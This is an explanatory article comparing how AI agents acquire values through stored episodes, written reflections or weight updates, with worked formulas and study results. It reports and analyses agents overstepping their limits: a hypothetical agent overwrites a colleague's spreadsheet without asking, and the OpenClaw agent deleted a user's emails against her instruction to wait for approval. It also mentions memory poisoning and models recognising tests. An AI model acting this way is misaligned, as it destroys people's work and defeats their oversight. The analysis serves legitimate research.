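# Learning Values from Remembered Episodes or from Weight Updates

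## In what ways can an agent's experience change its later conduct?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or an email account. What happens in one task can affect how the agent behaves in later ones. A developer can train the model on the experience, software around the model can keep a record of the task and show it to the model again, or the model can write itself a short lesson. People mostly use these methods to make agents more competent. They can also change what an agent does when finishing the job conflicts with something else that matters, such as the need for another person's permission. In that sense, an agent can learn values as well as skills from experience.

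In a hypothetical case, an agent has until five o'clock to send out a sales forecast. Its script fails on a spreadsheet that a colleague has been editing all morning in the team's shared folder. The agent overwrites the spreadsheet with a version that works, so the forecast goes out on time, but the colleague's edits are lost. The user who set the task writes back that the agent should have asked first.

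That complaint can affect the agent's work next month only if it changes the model's weights or returns as text in its context. The weights are numbers set by training, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is the text the model receives when it acts: standing instructions, the task, the results of its steps so far, and anything that software has added from earlier tasks. Apart from some random sampling, the weights and context determine what a language model writes, including the commands that operate its tools. If the context is lost when the task ends, the next job starts with the same weights and no trace of the spreadsheet. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that each session begins with a fresh context window.

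### What each route keeps

Suppose the developer trains on the incident. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, makes the model slightly less likely to overwrite in such a situation and slightly more likely to ask. This changes the model's tendencies but leaves no record of the spreadsheet that a person could look up. A developer would be unlikely to train on one incident alone, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training on many simulated incidents much like it. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during a run. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards some outcomes over others, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added prompting in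 the command-line tool so that the model would clear up conflicts with the user before continuing.

A stored episode is a record of what happened: the request and its deadline, the error message, the listing that showed who had last saved the spreadsheet, the command that overwrote it, and the complaint. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call such a record a trajectory and define it as the sequence of observations and actions in one session. The record includes no stated lesson, so if software retrieves it for a similar task, the model has to work out at that point what it implies.

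A reflection is a lesson drawn from the record in advance, such as "Ask before changing files you do not own." It is short and anyone can read it, but it leaves out the deadline and whether the colleague was at her desk. It is also only one of the lessons that the record supports. Others are to make a backup before overwriting anything, to treat a file that someone saved today as in use, and to warn the user at three o'clock that the deadline is at risk. Whoever writes the reflection, often the model itself, chooses one of these lessons, and if the record is then discarded, only that lesson is available for later tasks.

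An agent can easily draw the wrong lesson from an episode, because similar damage can have quite different causes. In July 2026, some users found that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. Most commonly, the agent was running with full access and no sandbox, tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory to make a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. A reflection about asking permission would not have addressed this cause, because the model had got a path wrong rather than chosen its task over the users' files.

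A case from February 2026 is closer to the invented one. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to take no action on her email until she approved. It deleted and archived hundreds of messages anyway. The Daily Star printed their subsequent exchange in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In a very clear example of a reflection, the agent admitted breaking her instruction and told her that its memory now held a firm rule to present its plan first and wait for her clear consent before doing anything.

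### Notation

A single formula covers all three routes:

y ~ π_θ( · | x, M(x))

Here x is the task, including the standing instructions and whatever the agent has observed so far, and y is what the agent does next. M is the store of memories, and M(x) is the part that software retrieves for this task. The policy π_θ is the model with weights θ, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The formula slightly simplifies the one Luo and colleagues use, which separates the standing instructions from the current observation. A weight update replaces θ with some new θ′, while storing episodes or reflections replaces M with M′ and leaves θ unchanged.

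If M and M′ return the same text for a task x, the probability of every action on x is unchanged, so a new memory cannot affect a task for which it is not retrieved. A weight update changes θ, which enters into every decision, so it can alter conduct on tasks that have nothing to do with shared folders, whether or not it does so in practice.

Memories are not inherently narrow, because their reach depends on the retrieval rule. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation, and opens more detailed notes only when the model decides it needs them. If the sentence about other people's files is in that part of the index, it is loaded for every task, but if it is in a detailed note, it might go unread when it is needed.

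Researchers usually distinguish only between changing an agent's weights (θ) and changing its external memory (M). *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts methods of agent learning by whether they update the weights, a persistent external memory, or both, and *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) calls the two sides parametric and nonparametric. *Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) attributes the popularity of external memory partly to a wish to avoid the risks of weight updates, but adds that stores which only append and retrieve tend to fill the context and return irrelevant material as they grow. The distinction between weights and memory may be enough for skills, but for values it hides the difference between a record from which the agent still has to draw a lesson and a sentence that states the lesson.

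A system described as having "memory" may store episodes or update its weights. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), an agent that is running out of context turns its session into questions and answers and immediately trains on them, changing a small set of extra weights alongside the main ones. The paper calls this parametric memory, but in the notation above it is a weight update. It happens during use, and no developer chooses the examples.

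### Memory in current products

Many people already use agents that carry information from one session to the next. Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default in local sessions. User corrections are one of the four kinds of note it saves, so it might keep the complaint about the spreadsheet. The notes are plain text files that the user can open, edit or delete. GitHub's Copilot Memory, still in public preview, stores facts about a code repository with citations to the code that supports them. Copilot checks those citations against the current code before it uses a fact, and it deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

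Codex can do something similar, though the feature is off by default. According to OpenAI's developer page *Memories*, Codex's memory files hold summaries and supporting evidence from earlier conversations, so they combine a reflection with part of the episode.

ChatGPT combines the routes differently. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that past chats and saved memories can shape later answers, and that OpenAI may also use both to improve its models if the user of a personal account leaves the relevant setting on. The same remark can therefore influence later answers as stored text and also contribute to a later weight update.

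### What "values" means, and how developers measure them

An agent's values, in the sense that matters for the file incident, are its stable dispositions about what to do when considerations conflict. In that incident, the forecast was due but the spreadsheet belonged to someone else. An agent that reliably stops to ask in such cases has a different value from one that reliably presses on, and we can establish this without settling whether either agent wants anything. One polite question is little evidence of a stable disposition, which has to appear across many tasks with different wording and stakes.

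Values in this sense depend on both θ and M(x), because conduct does. Two copies of a model with identical weights may act differently under a deadline if only one receives the note about other people's files. It may seem odd to call this a difference in values when one copy is merely following a note. The distinction matters in practice because a disposition that depends on a note lasts only as long as the model keeps receiving the note and the note keeps having an effect.

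Developers measure such dispositions by the behavior they produce. In the simplest test, testers send requests that the model should refuse and count how often it produces nothing that the rules forbid. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model), OpenAI reports that the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.934 out of 1 on requests about violent crime. The test used conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly.

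Testing how an agent handles conflicting aims requires two scores. The same card reports a test of this kind that closely resembles the file incident. The model has to complete a task without overwriting user changes that the testers have planted in its working environment. On avoiding overwrites alone, the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83. On avoiding overwrites and also getting the task right, both scored 0.44. The combined score is more informative, because an agent that did nothing would never overwrite anything. If both figures come from the same runs, GPT-5.5 finished the task correctly in half of the runs where it spared the user's changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 53%. In that case, Sol was slightly less careful but slightly more effective when it was careful, which neither score alone would show.

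A difference in prompting complicates the comparison between the two models. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompting, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without that prompting. Part of the older model's caution therefore came from its context, while the newer model's was meant to come from its weights.

The third thing developers test is respect for permissions. OpenAI checks whether a model operating a computer asks for confirmation before it acts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary work. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI later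 cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and pointed to signs that the model can tell when it is in a test. The same caution applies to every figure in this paragraph and the two before it, because they describe dispositions under test conditions, and an agent with months of accumulated memories is a different M from the one tested.

In reinforcement learning, "value" means something different: a value estimate predicts how much reward an action or a situation will lead to. *MemRL* (2026) stores each experience with an estimate of its usefulness and describes retrieval as a "value-based decision process". *MemQ* (2026) extends this kind of estimate to feedback that arrives late. Neither paper is about values in the sense of the file incident, and the two senses can conflict. If the reward is for sending the forecast on time, the episode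 with the overwritten spreadsheet gets a high value estimate, and a system that retrieves by value estimate will retrieve it as an example to follow.

### Inspectable, robust, correctable

Whether a route is a good way to teach values depends on at least three properties, and each of them is open to experiment.

A route is inspectable if a person can read what the agent learned and predict its conduct from that. The lesson has to be readable, which a tester can check by giving people the stored material and asking them what it teaches. It also has to govern what the agent does, which the tester can check by changing or removing the text and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Researchers use the term "experience faithfulness" for the degree to which an agent's decisions depend on the content of a retrieved memory.

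Yue's emails show that an instruction can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. Her instruction to wait for approval was readable in the conversation. But by her account, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost it during compaction, the step in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context. Even when text reaches the model, the model may not follow it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memories as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, it advises using a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point. OpenAI likewise tells Codex users not to make memories the only source for rules that must always apply.

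A route is robust if faulty or planted experience does little harm, which can be tested by inserting some and measuring the harm. In the file incident, the user may have misremembered, and the spreadsheet may have been the agent's own output from the day before. Or someone could plant a false record that everyone on the team is happy for agents to overwrite shared files. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose state persists between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, when a check on the current prompt would find nothing wrong.

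A route is correctable if someone can remove a bad lesson together with its effects. Suppose the agent took the complaint too broadly and now asks before saving even its own drafts. The strict test is to remove that lesson and compare the agent with one that never had it. Pressing delete may not remove the lesson or all its effects. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* warns that asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it, and that permanent deletion must be done in the GitHub settings. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in research systems, where deleting a record from the main store leaves summaries made from it in place. Of the 435 works they coded, 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's state.

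## How does a weight update turn experience into a disposition?

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step its weights assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The command that overwrote the colleague's spreadsheet was a string of tokens. An agent is disposed to overwrite files if its weights make such strings likely when a file is in the way. Developers mostly change that disposition by showing the model what it should have done or by letting it act and scoring the result.

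### Learning from a demonstration

In supervised fine-tuning, someone first writes a good response y* to the task x. After the file incident, y* might be a message asking the colleague whether the agent may replace her spreadsheet. Software then runs the task and the response through the model and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of y*. The loss adds up how improbable those tokens were:

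L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

Here y*_t is the token at position t and y*_<t is everything before it. The loss is zero only if the model gave every token a probability of 1. Its gradient, ∇L, measures how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, so the software moves every weight a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The step size η is also called the learning rate. A training run repeats this over many demonstrations.

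This training is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it did not write. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this causes problems in use, when the model continues from its own earlier tokens and an early mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covered. The loss also counts only the tokens of y*, so it gives no credit for good alternatives, such as making a backup first.

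### Learning from a reward

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, which makes it on-policy. The model samples a response y, and a test, a person or another model gives it a reward. Training then makes that response more or less likely:

θ ← θ + η A ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline. The step raises the probability of y if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative.

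A standard version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses the average reward of a group of attempts as the baseline. Suppose the agent tries the forecast task eight times, overwriting the file in six attempts, for a reward of 0, and asking first in two, for a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so the attempts that asked get an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25. Some implementations also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO also limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability.

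*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses of this scheme. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so an agent that never asks cannot learn to ask this way. Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so the harmless step of listing the folder's contents is penalized as much as the command that destroyed the edits.

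### One update, worked through

A toy agent with two weights is enough to show what such a step does. Its probability of overwriting a file is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ))

where φ describes the situation and w holds the weights. The first number in φ is 1 if an existing file is blocking the task. The second is 1 if someone else saved that file today. The weights start at w = (0.5, 0.5).

The file incident has φ = (1, 1), so w·φ = 1 and the agent overwrites with probability 73%. If the file in the way is instead the agent's own draft from yesterday, φ = (1, 0), so w·φ = 0.5 and the probability is 62%.

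The agent overwrites the colleague's spreadsheet and gets a reward of −1, which serves as the advantage. For this kind of policy, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)φ, or about (0.27, 0.27). With a step size of 1, the weights become (0.23, 0.23). The probability of overwriting falls to 61% in the incident and to 56% for the agent's own draft, a situation that never appeared in training.

The second probability fell because the two situations share a weight. Weight updates generalise through shared weights, and developers rely on this. OpenAI's training on simulated user edits, for example, would be of little use if it affected only those simulations. The shared weight also makes the agent less willing to overwrite its own old draft, even though doing so was harmless. If training on the incident continues until the agent overwrites in that situation only 10% of the time, the probability that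 it overwrites its own draft drops to 25%.

These two weights could represent the right distinction. With w = (2, −4), the agent would overwrite its own draft 88% of the time and a colleague's file 12% of the time. But the incident alone cannot produce these weights, because both features were present and the update lowers both weights by the same amount. The agent would also need experience of cases where overwriting was fine.

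Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights further in this example. One demonstration of asking, at the same step size, moves them to (−0.23, −0.23), which cuts the probability of overwriting to 39% in the incident and 44% for the draft. The gradient is larger because the demonstrated response was unlikely before the update. A rewarded attempt at asking would have had the same effect, but the agent asks only 27% of the time.

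Because a real model has billions of weights and its internal features are unlabeled, nobody can list in advance every situation that shares features with the spreadsheet. The overlap can be much wider than a developer expects. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on narrow bad data produces broad bad behavior.

### What a low-rank adapter changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter is a cheaper alternative that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W, the adapter trains two thin matrices, B and A (unrelated to the advantage above), and the model then uses

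W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix's output, but it does not restrict the change to particular tasks, because every input that passes through W also passes through BA. The toy update had only one direction, (1, 1), and still affected every situation where either feature was present.

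### Catastrophic forgetting and the older remedies

When a model trains on one thing after another, side effects can build up, and the model can lose earlier abilities or dispositions. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The problem is much older than language models, and *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from 1989. It arises because the loss function for a new task contains no term for the old ones. If both tasks depend on the same weight, training can change that weight in a way that improves the new task but ruins the old one.

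One early remedy was replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. With replay, the toy agent would train on its own drafts alongside the incident, so that the two weights could move apart. Replay requires the old data, which people who fine-tune a model they did not build often lack.

Another remedy penalises changes to important weights. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017 and adds a term to the loss:

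L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i^old)²

F_i estimates how much performance on the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If the developer wants to preserve how the toy agent handles its own drafts, the first weight gets a large F, and training mostly changes the second. Weights of (0.5, −2.7) would lower the rate of overwriting in the incident to 10% and leave the rate for drafts at 62%. The developer still has to choose which old tasks to measure importance on, so replay and weight penalties can protect a value only if someone thought to include examples of it.

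A third approach compares the model's outputs with those of a frozen earlier copy and penalises the difference. Several studies in 2025 found that on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains the model on text it generates itself, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without such a penalty. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, and developers often have only a demonstration or a complaint.

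### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation is a way to do on-policy training with a demonstration. The same model serves as the teacher, which receives the task and the demonstration c, and as the student, which receives only the task. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at each point in that response toward those the teacher would have given. If this works, the demonstration's effect persists after it is removed from the context, so the method could also be used for consolidation, which moves an agent's written lessons into its weights.

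In policy-gradient terms, each token gets its own advantage:

A_t = log [ π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Suppose the student would overwrite with probability 73%, and the teacher, which is the same model shown the colleague's complaint, would do so with probability 10%. The advantage of overwriting is log(0.10/0.73), or about −2.0. At an earlier token where teacher and student agree, such as one in the command that lists the folder, the advantage is about zero. If the model understands the complaint, the penalty therefore falls on the choice to overwrite rather than on the earlier command.

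Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They trained copies of it on chemistry questions, tool calls or medical questions and scored each copy on six tests of abilities the model already had. On chemistry, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 66.2% with supervised fine-tuning and to 70.2% with self-distillation. The average score on the six tests fell from 65.5 to 53.4 with supervised fine-tuning but only to 64.5 with self-distillation. The test closest to a value measures whether the model follows precise instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry cut that score from 74.3 to 35.3, while self-distillation cut it to 66.8.

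They then trained one model on the three skills in turn. The model kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, while with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined once training on the next began. Self-distillation took about four times as long to train. Very small models were also poor teachers, because they learned too little from the demonstration in their context.

Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher feedback instead of an expert demonstration: error messages, failed tests and, where available, a successful attempt by the model itself. They compared self-distillation with GRPO on 131 programming problems, using Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with self-distillation and to 41.2% with GRPO. On held-out tests of other abilities, the average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with self-distillation and to 41.8 with GRPO. Self-distillation did better on both measures, but mostly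 on learning the new task. The difference in forgetting was 0.6 points after training on a single task, which is weak evidence about an agent that will keep training for months.

### Collapse over a longer sequence

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a longer sequence and got a very different result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After each stage they scored it on ten tests covering the four domains, logic and general knowledge. The self-distillation teacher either kept its original weights or moved them 5% of the way toward the student's at each step.

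| Average score after each stage | Start | Mathematics | Science | Tool use | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Self-distillation, frozen teacher | 61.6 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 |
| Self-distillation, moving teacher | 61.6 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With the frozen teacher, self-distillation kept pace for two stages and then deteriorated sharply. Its score on one tool-use test fell from 48.9 before training to 9.9 at the end, even though its training included tool use. With the moving teacher, the model collapsed in the third stage and endlessly repeated the formatting command that marks a final answer in mathematics. Wang and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. The student overuses the command, and the teacher, which is partly a copy of the student, assigns it a high probability. The next update then makes the command even more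 frequent. When coding came third instead of tool use, the model kept most of its abilities but lost nearly all of its ability to use tools.

The damage also followed the pattern expected from the toy agent. After self-distillation on a single domain, scores mostly improved on tests very similar to the training data, and mostly held steady or improved on very different ones. The largest losses came in between, on tests related closely enough to the training data for the update to affect them but not closely enough to benefit. The agent's own draft was related to the colleague's spreadsheet in the same way. Training on mathematics with the frozen teacher, for example, raised the score on one mathematics test from 73.9 to 84.3 and lowered the score on a graduate-level science test from 62.9 to 58.7.

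Not every model collapsed. Olmo-3-7B-Think averaged 46.0 before the four stages of self-distillation and 45.6 after them, while GRPO raised its average to 59.9.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues compared it mainly with GRPO. Self-distillation can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause far more than GRPO. Wang and colleagues found this order when they ran all three methods on a version of Qwen3-4B without long reasoning. The model's average score started at 51.6, and after three stages of training it was 71.8 with GRPO, 11.6 with self-distillation and zero with supervised fine-tuning.

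The learning rate probably matters to the conflict with Hübotter and colleagues, who also compared self-distillation with GRPO. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, self-distillation used ten times GRPO's learning rate and 32 questions per step against GRPO's 8, so some of the extra forgetting may come from larger steps and more data. Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after a run at the lower of those two rates. But a high rate does not always lead to collapse. Khamis and colleagues used twice the higher rate to train the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on tool use and then on science, and ordinary self-distillation lost only 2.1 points on tool use after the switch. Their runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens, compared with more than 14,000 in the main experiment that collapsed. Since every token is a training target, a long response gives the model many more chances to pick up the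 teacher's quirks.

Long reasoning may also cause problems. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with a teacher that could see the solution to each mathematics problem. All five got worse at competition mathematics, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when reasoning was on during training, but only to 59.0% when it was off. Because the teacher could already see the answer, it gave lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe" at points where the student was reconsidering. Hübotter and colleagues had reasoning turned off, which fits this explanation. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the Qwen3-4B version without long reasoning also deteriorated badly.

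The finding about doubt could matter for values. An agent about to overwrite a file needs to stop and reconsider, and a teacher that has seen the outcome might train away that habit along with unnecessary words. This is speculative because Kaur and colleagues tested only mathematics and number puzzles. The other self-distillation studies also measured abilities. They did not measure, for example, whether models still refused harmful requests, although self-training can weaken refusals too.

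Theory also gives a reason to expect self-distillation to change a model more than necessary. Suppose the agent overwrites 73% of the time, asks 18% of the time and makes a backup 9% of the time, and that asking and making a backup are equally good. To succeed 90% of the time with the least overall change, it should scale up both good responses in proportion, to 60% and 30%. A teacher that has seen a demonstration of asking might instead favour 88% asking and 2% backups. The success rate is the same, but the distance from the original model is 1.17 instead of 0.88. This is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, which is zero for identical distributions. Wang and colleagues prove the general result, but their theorem compares the teacher with an ideal policy that GRPO may not reach, and they assume without proof that the extra distance causes forgetting.

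Their experiments give that assumption some support. Mathematics training lowered the model's score on logic puzzles from 81.6 to 74.5. Keeping only half of the weight change raised the score to 76.4, and keeping only the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix, again at half strength, raised it to 79.4. In both cases the model kept most of its gain in mathematics.

Khamis and colleagues instead limit how far the model moves during training. Because many small steps can add up to a large change, they add a mild penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the original model. They also weaken the teacher's influence early on. Across four models, two training tasks and six tests, 73% of scores fell by no more than half a point, compared with 52% for the best competing method. Removing only the penalty reduced retention in 26 of 32 comparisons. In the two-task sequence, however, their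 method lost 2.0 points on the first skill, almost the same as ordinary self-distillation. The frozen copy was made before either task, so it did not include what the model learned from the first.

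## How does a stored episode guide a later decision?

A developer who stores the spreadsheet incident instead of training on it leaves the agent's weights unchanged and so avoids catastrophic forgetting. But the record can affect a later decision only if software retrieves it and something applies it to the new situation.

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models, under the name case-based reasoning. A case-based system solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past one, adapting its solution and storing the result. Janet Kolodner built what may be the first such system, CYRUS, at Yale in the early 1980s. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

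### The cycle of case-based reasoning

In their survey *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of someone he treated two weeks earlier, so he uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to guide the new ones. This is sensible if the two patients share important symptoms rather than an irrelevant trait such as hair color.

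A language-model agent can go through the same four steps. Suppose that next month the agent has to send an inventory report, and a file in the shared folder is blocking its script.

To retrieve a case, software passes the task description to an encoder, a model that turns text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. The software compares the new embedding with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It picks the k nearest records. Cosine similarity gives a single number for the whole text and doesn't explain the match. Some older systems compared cases in more detail. PROTOS, for example, stored how much each feature of a case had mattered to its solution and searched for an explanation of why two cases matched.

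A system can reuse an old solution by copying it or adapting it. Adaptation used to require a lot of hand-built knowledge. For example, CASEY, which diagnosed heart disease, had rules for changing an old explanation to fit a new patient. With a language model, the software places the retrieved episode in the context, and the model infers which parts apply to the new case. The model may also copy what the agent did last time, including its mistakes.

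Revising means checking whether the solution worked and repairing it if it did not. Aamodt and Plaza point out that in medicine the outcome may not be known for months, and that a system which stores the case in the meantime has to mark it as unevaluated. The file incident involves a shorter delay. If the colleague does not open her spreadsheet until Thursday, a record written on Tuesday describes a forecast that went out on time, and for two days it counts as evidence in favor of overwriting files.

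The kind of feedback matters too. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent on simulated banking requests, using their own company's memory system. The agent attempted each task four times. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Their system stores short rules instead of whole episodes, but any agent that learns from its own record needs some source of feedback. In the file incident, an automatic check that the forecast was sent would have reported success, and only the user's complaint showed that anything had gone wrong.

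Finally, the system retains the case. Aamodt and Plaza recommend keeping failures as well as successes. For example, CHEF, a recipe-planning program, used its past failures to predict what might go wrong with a new plan. For a language-model agent, retaining a case means writing a new record and its embedding to the store. Tablan and colleagues allow this only after the episode has ended and the feedback has arrived, so that the agent cannot save a mistake mid-episode while confident that it is right.

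This approach is attractive partly because storing an experience is usually easier than generalizing from it. For example, the shipbuilder General Dynamics developed a program to help engineers select and adjust valves for shipboard pipelines. The first version, begun in 1986, used rules, which turned out to be brittle and hard to maintain. A case-based version replaced it in 1990, handled about 20,000 problems in its first ten months and cut the cost of dealing with them by about 10%. The developers used the earlier rules to organize the cases.

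### Episodic control

Episodic control formalizes a similar idea in reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table of situations it has been in, the actions it took there and the reward that followed. In a new situation, it estimates the value of each action from the most similar situations in the table, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, stored the highest reward the agent had ever obtained by taking a given action in a given situation. For a situation not in the table, they took a plain average over the k nearest ones. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, gave closer situations more weight:

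Q(s, a) = Σ_i w_i v_i, where w_i = k(s, s_i) / Σ_j k(s, s_j)

Here v_i is the stored value of taking action a in situation s_i, and k(s, s_i) measures how similar that situation is to the current one, s. Dividing by the total similarity makes the weights add up to 1.

Such an agent can learn from very few examples because a new entry takes effect at once. Gradient descent has to use small steps because tasks share weights, whereas adding a row to a table doesn't change the other rows. In a maze game about collecting apples and avoiding lemons, Blundell and colleagues' agent needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that took a standard method more than 40 million steps.

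Episodic control's advantage fades with experience. Pritzel and colleagues compared their episodic control agent with several others on 57 Atari games, including a deep Q-network, which learns its value estimates by gradient descent. On a scale where 100% is a human player's score, the median after 1 million frames was 16.7% for episodic control and −2.4% for the strongest version of the Q-network. After 10 million frames, the medians were 54.6% and 22.4%. By 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, the Q-network had overtaken episodic control, with 89.0% against 83.3%. Blundell and colleagues saw the same pattern in some of their games and attributed it to trained networks' ability to generalize beyond nearby situations.

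Blundell and colleagues' rule of storing only the best outcome would be dangerous for the file agent. If it overwrote the same kind of file ten times and destroyed someone's work in the first nine, the table would keep only the reward from the tenth. They note that the rule is unsuited to environments where chance affects the outcome, because a stored value can never fall. Later designs dropped the rule, and *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) also moved from storing separate situations to storing whole trajectories, which is closer to what agents store now.

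### Three episodes and one decision

Suppose the file agent chooses by a weighted average of this kind, using cosine similarity for the weights. Its store holds three episodes in which it overwrote a file. The first is the colleague's spreadsheet, with an outcome of −1. In the second it replaced its own old draft, and in the third a temporary log, both with an outcome of +1. Their similarities to the inventory task are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Asking first is worth 0, so the agent overwrites only if the estimate for overwriting is positive:

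(0.9 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) = −0.1 / 1.7 ≈ −0.06

The agent asks rather than overwriting the file, and anyone with access to the store can trace exactly why. The spreadsheet episode contributed −0.53 to the estimate, the draft +0.35 and the log +0.12. They can also work out that without the spreadsheet episode, the estimate would have been +1 and the agent would have overwritten the file. Working out the effect of removing a lesson stored in the weights would normally mean training the model again without the example.

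The same arithmetic shows how fragile the decision is. One record out of three determines it, and so does the way the software measures similarity. If the encoder had put the spreadsheet episode at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the estimate would have been +0.07. The choice of averaging rule matters as well:

| How the agent forms the estimate | Estimate for overwriting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine weights, all three records | −0.06 | Ask |
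| Without the spreadsheet episode | +1.00 | Overwrite |
| Spreadsheet similarity of 0.7 | +0.07 | Overwrite |
| Plain average, as in Blundell and colleagues | +0.33 | Overwrite |
| Inverse-distance weights, as in Pritzel and colleagues | −0.45 | Ask |

The last row assumes embeddings of length 1 and uses the formula from the Atari experiments, which gives close neighbors much more weight.

None of these rules checks whether the episodes are similar in the respect that matters. Who last saved the file may take up five words in a task description of several hundred, and an encoder could easily give more weight to shared words about reports and deadlines. Pritzel and colleagues faced this problem in games where a few pixels determine the value of each action. Blundell and colleagues' simpler agent compressed the screen at random and could not give those pixels more weight. Pritzel and colleagues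 used the reward to train the part of the network that represents the screen, so that its representations of situations calling for different actions could become less similar.

### ALEC: choosing text by remembered scores

*Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) applied this arithmetic to a language model's responses. Its method, ALEC, stores pieces of text with scores and uses them to steer what the model writes toward goals such as harmlessness.

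To build ALEC's memory, the language model first writes responses to training prompts, and a reward model, which predicts human preferences, scores the finished responses. Do and colleagues allowed only 1,000 scores, to imitate a setting where feedback is scarce. At each stage of writing, ALEC stores an embedding of the prompt and the response so far. The complete response gets the full score, and each earlier stage gets 0.9 times the score of the next.

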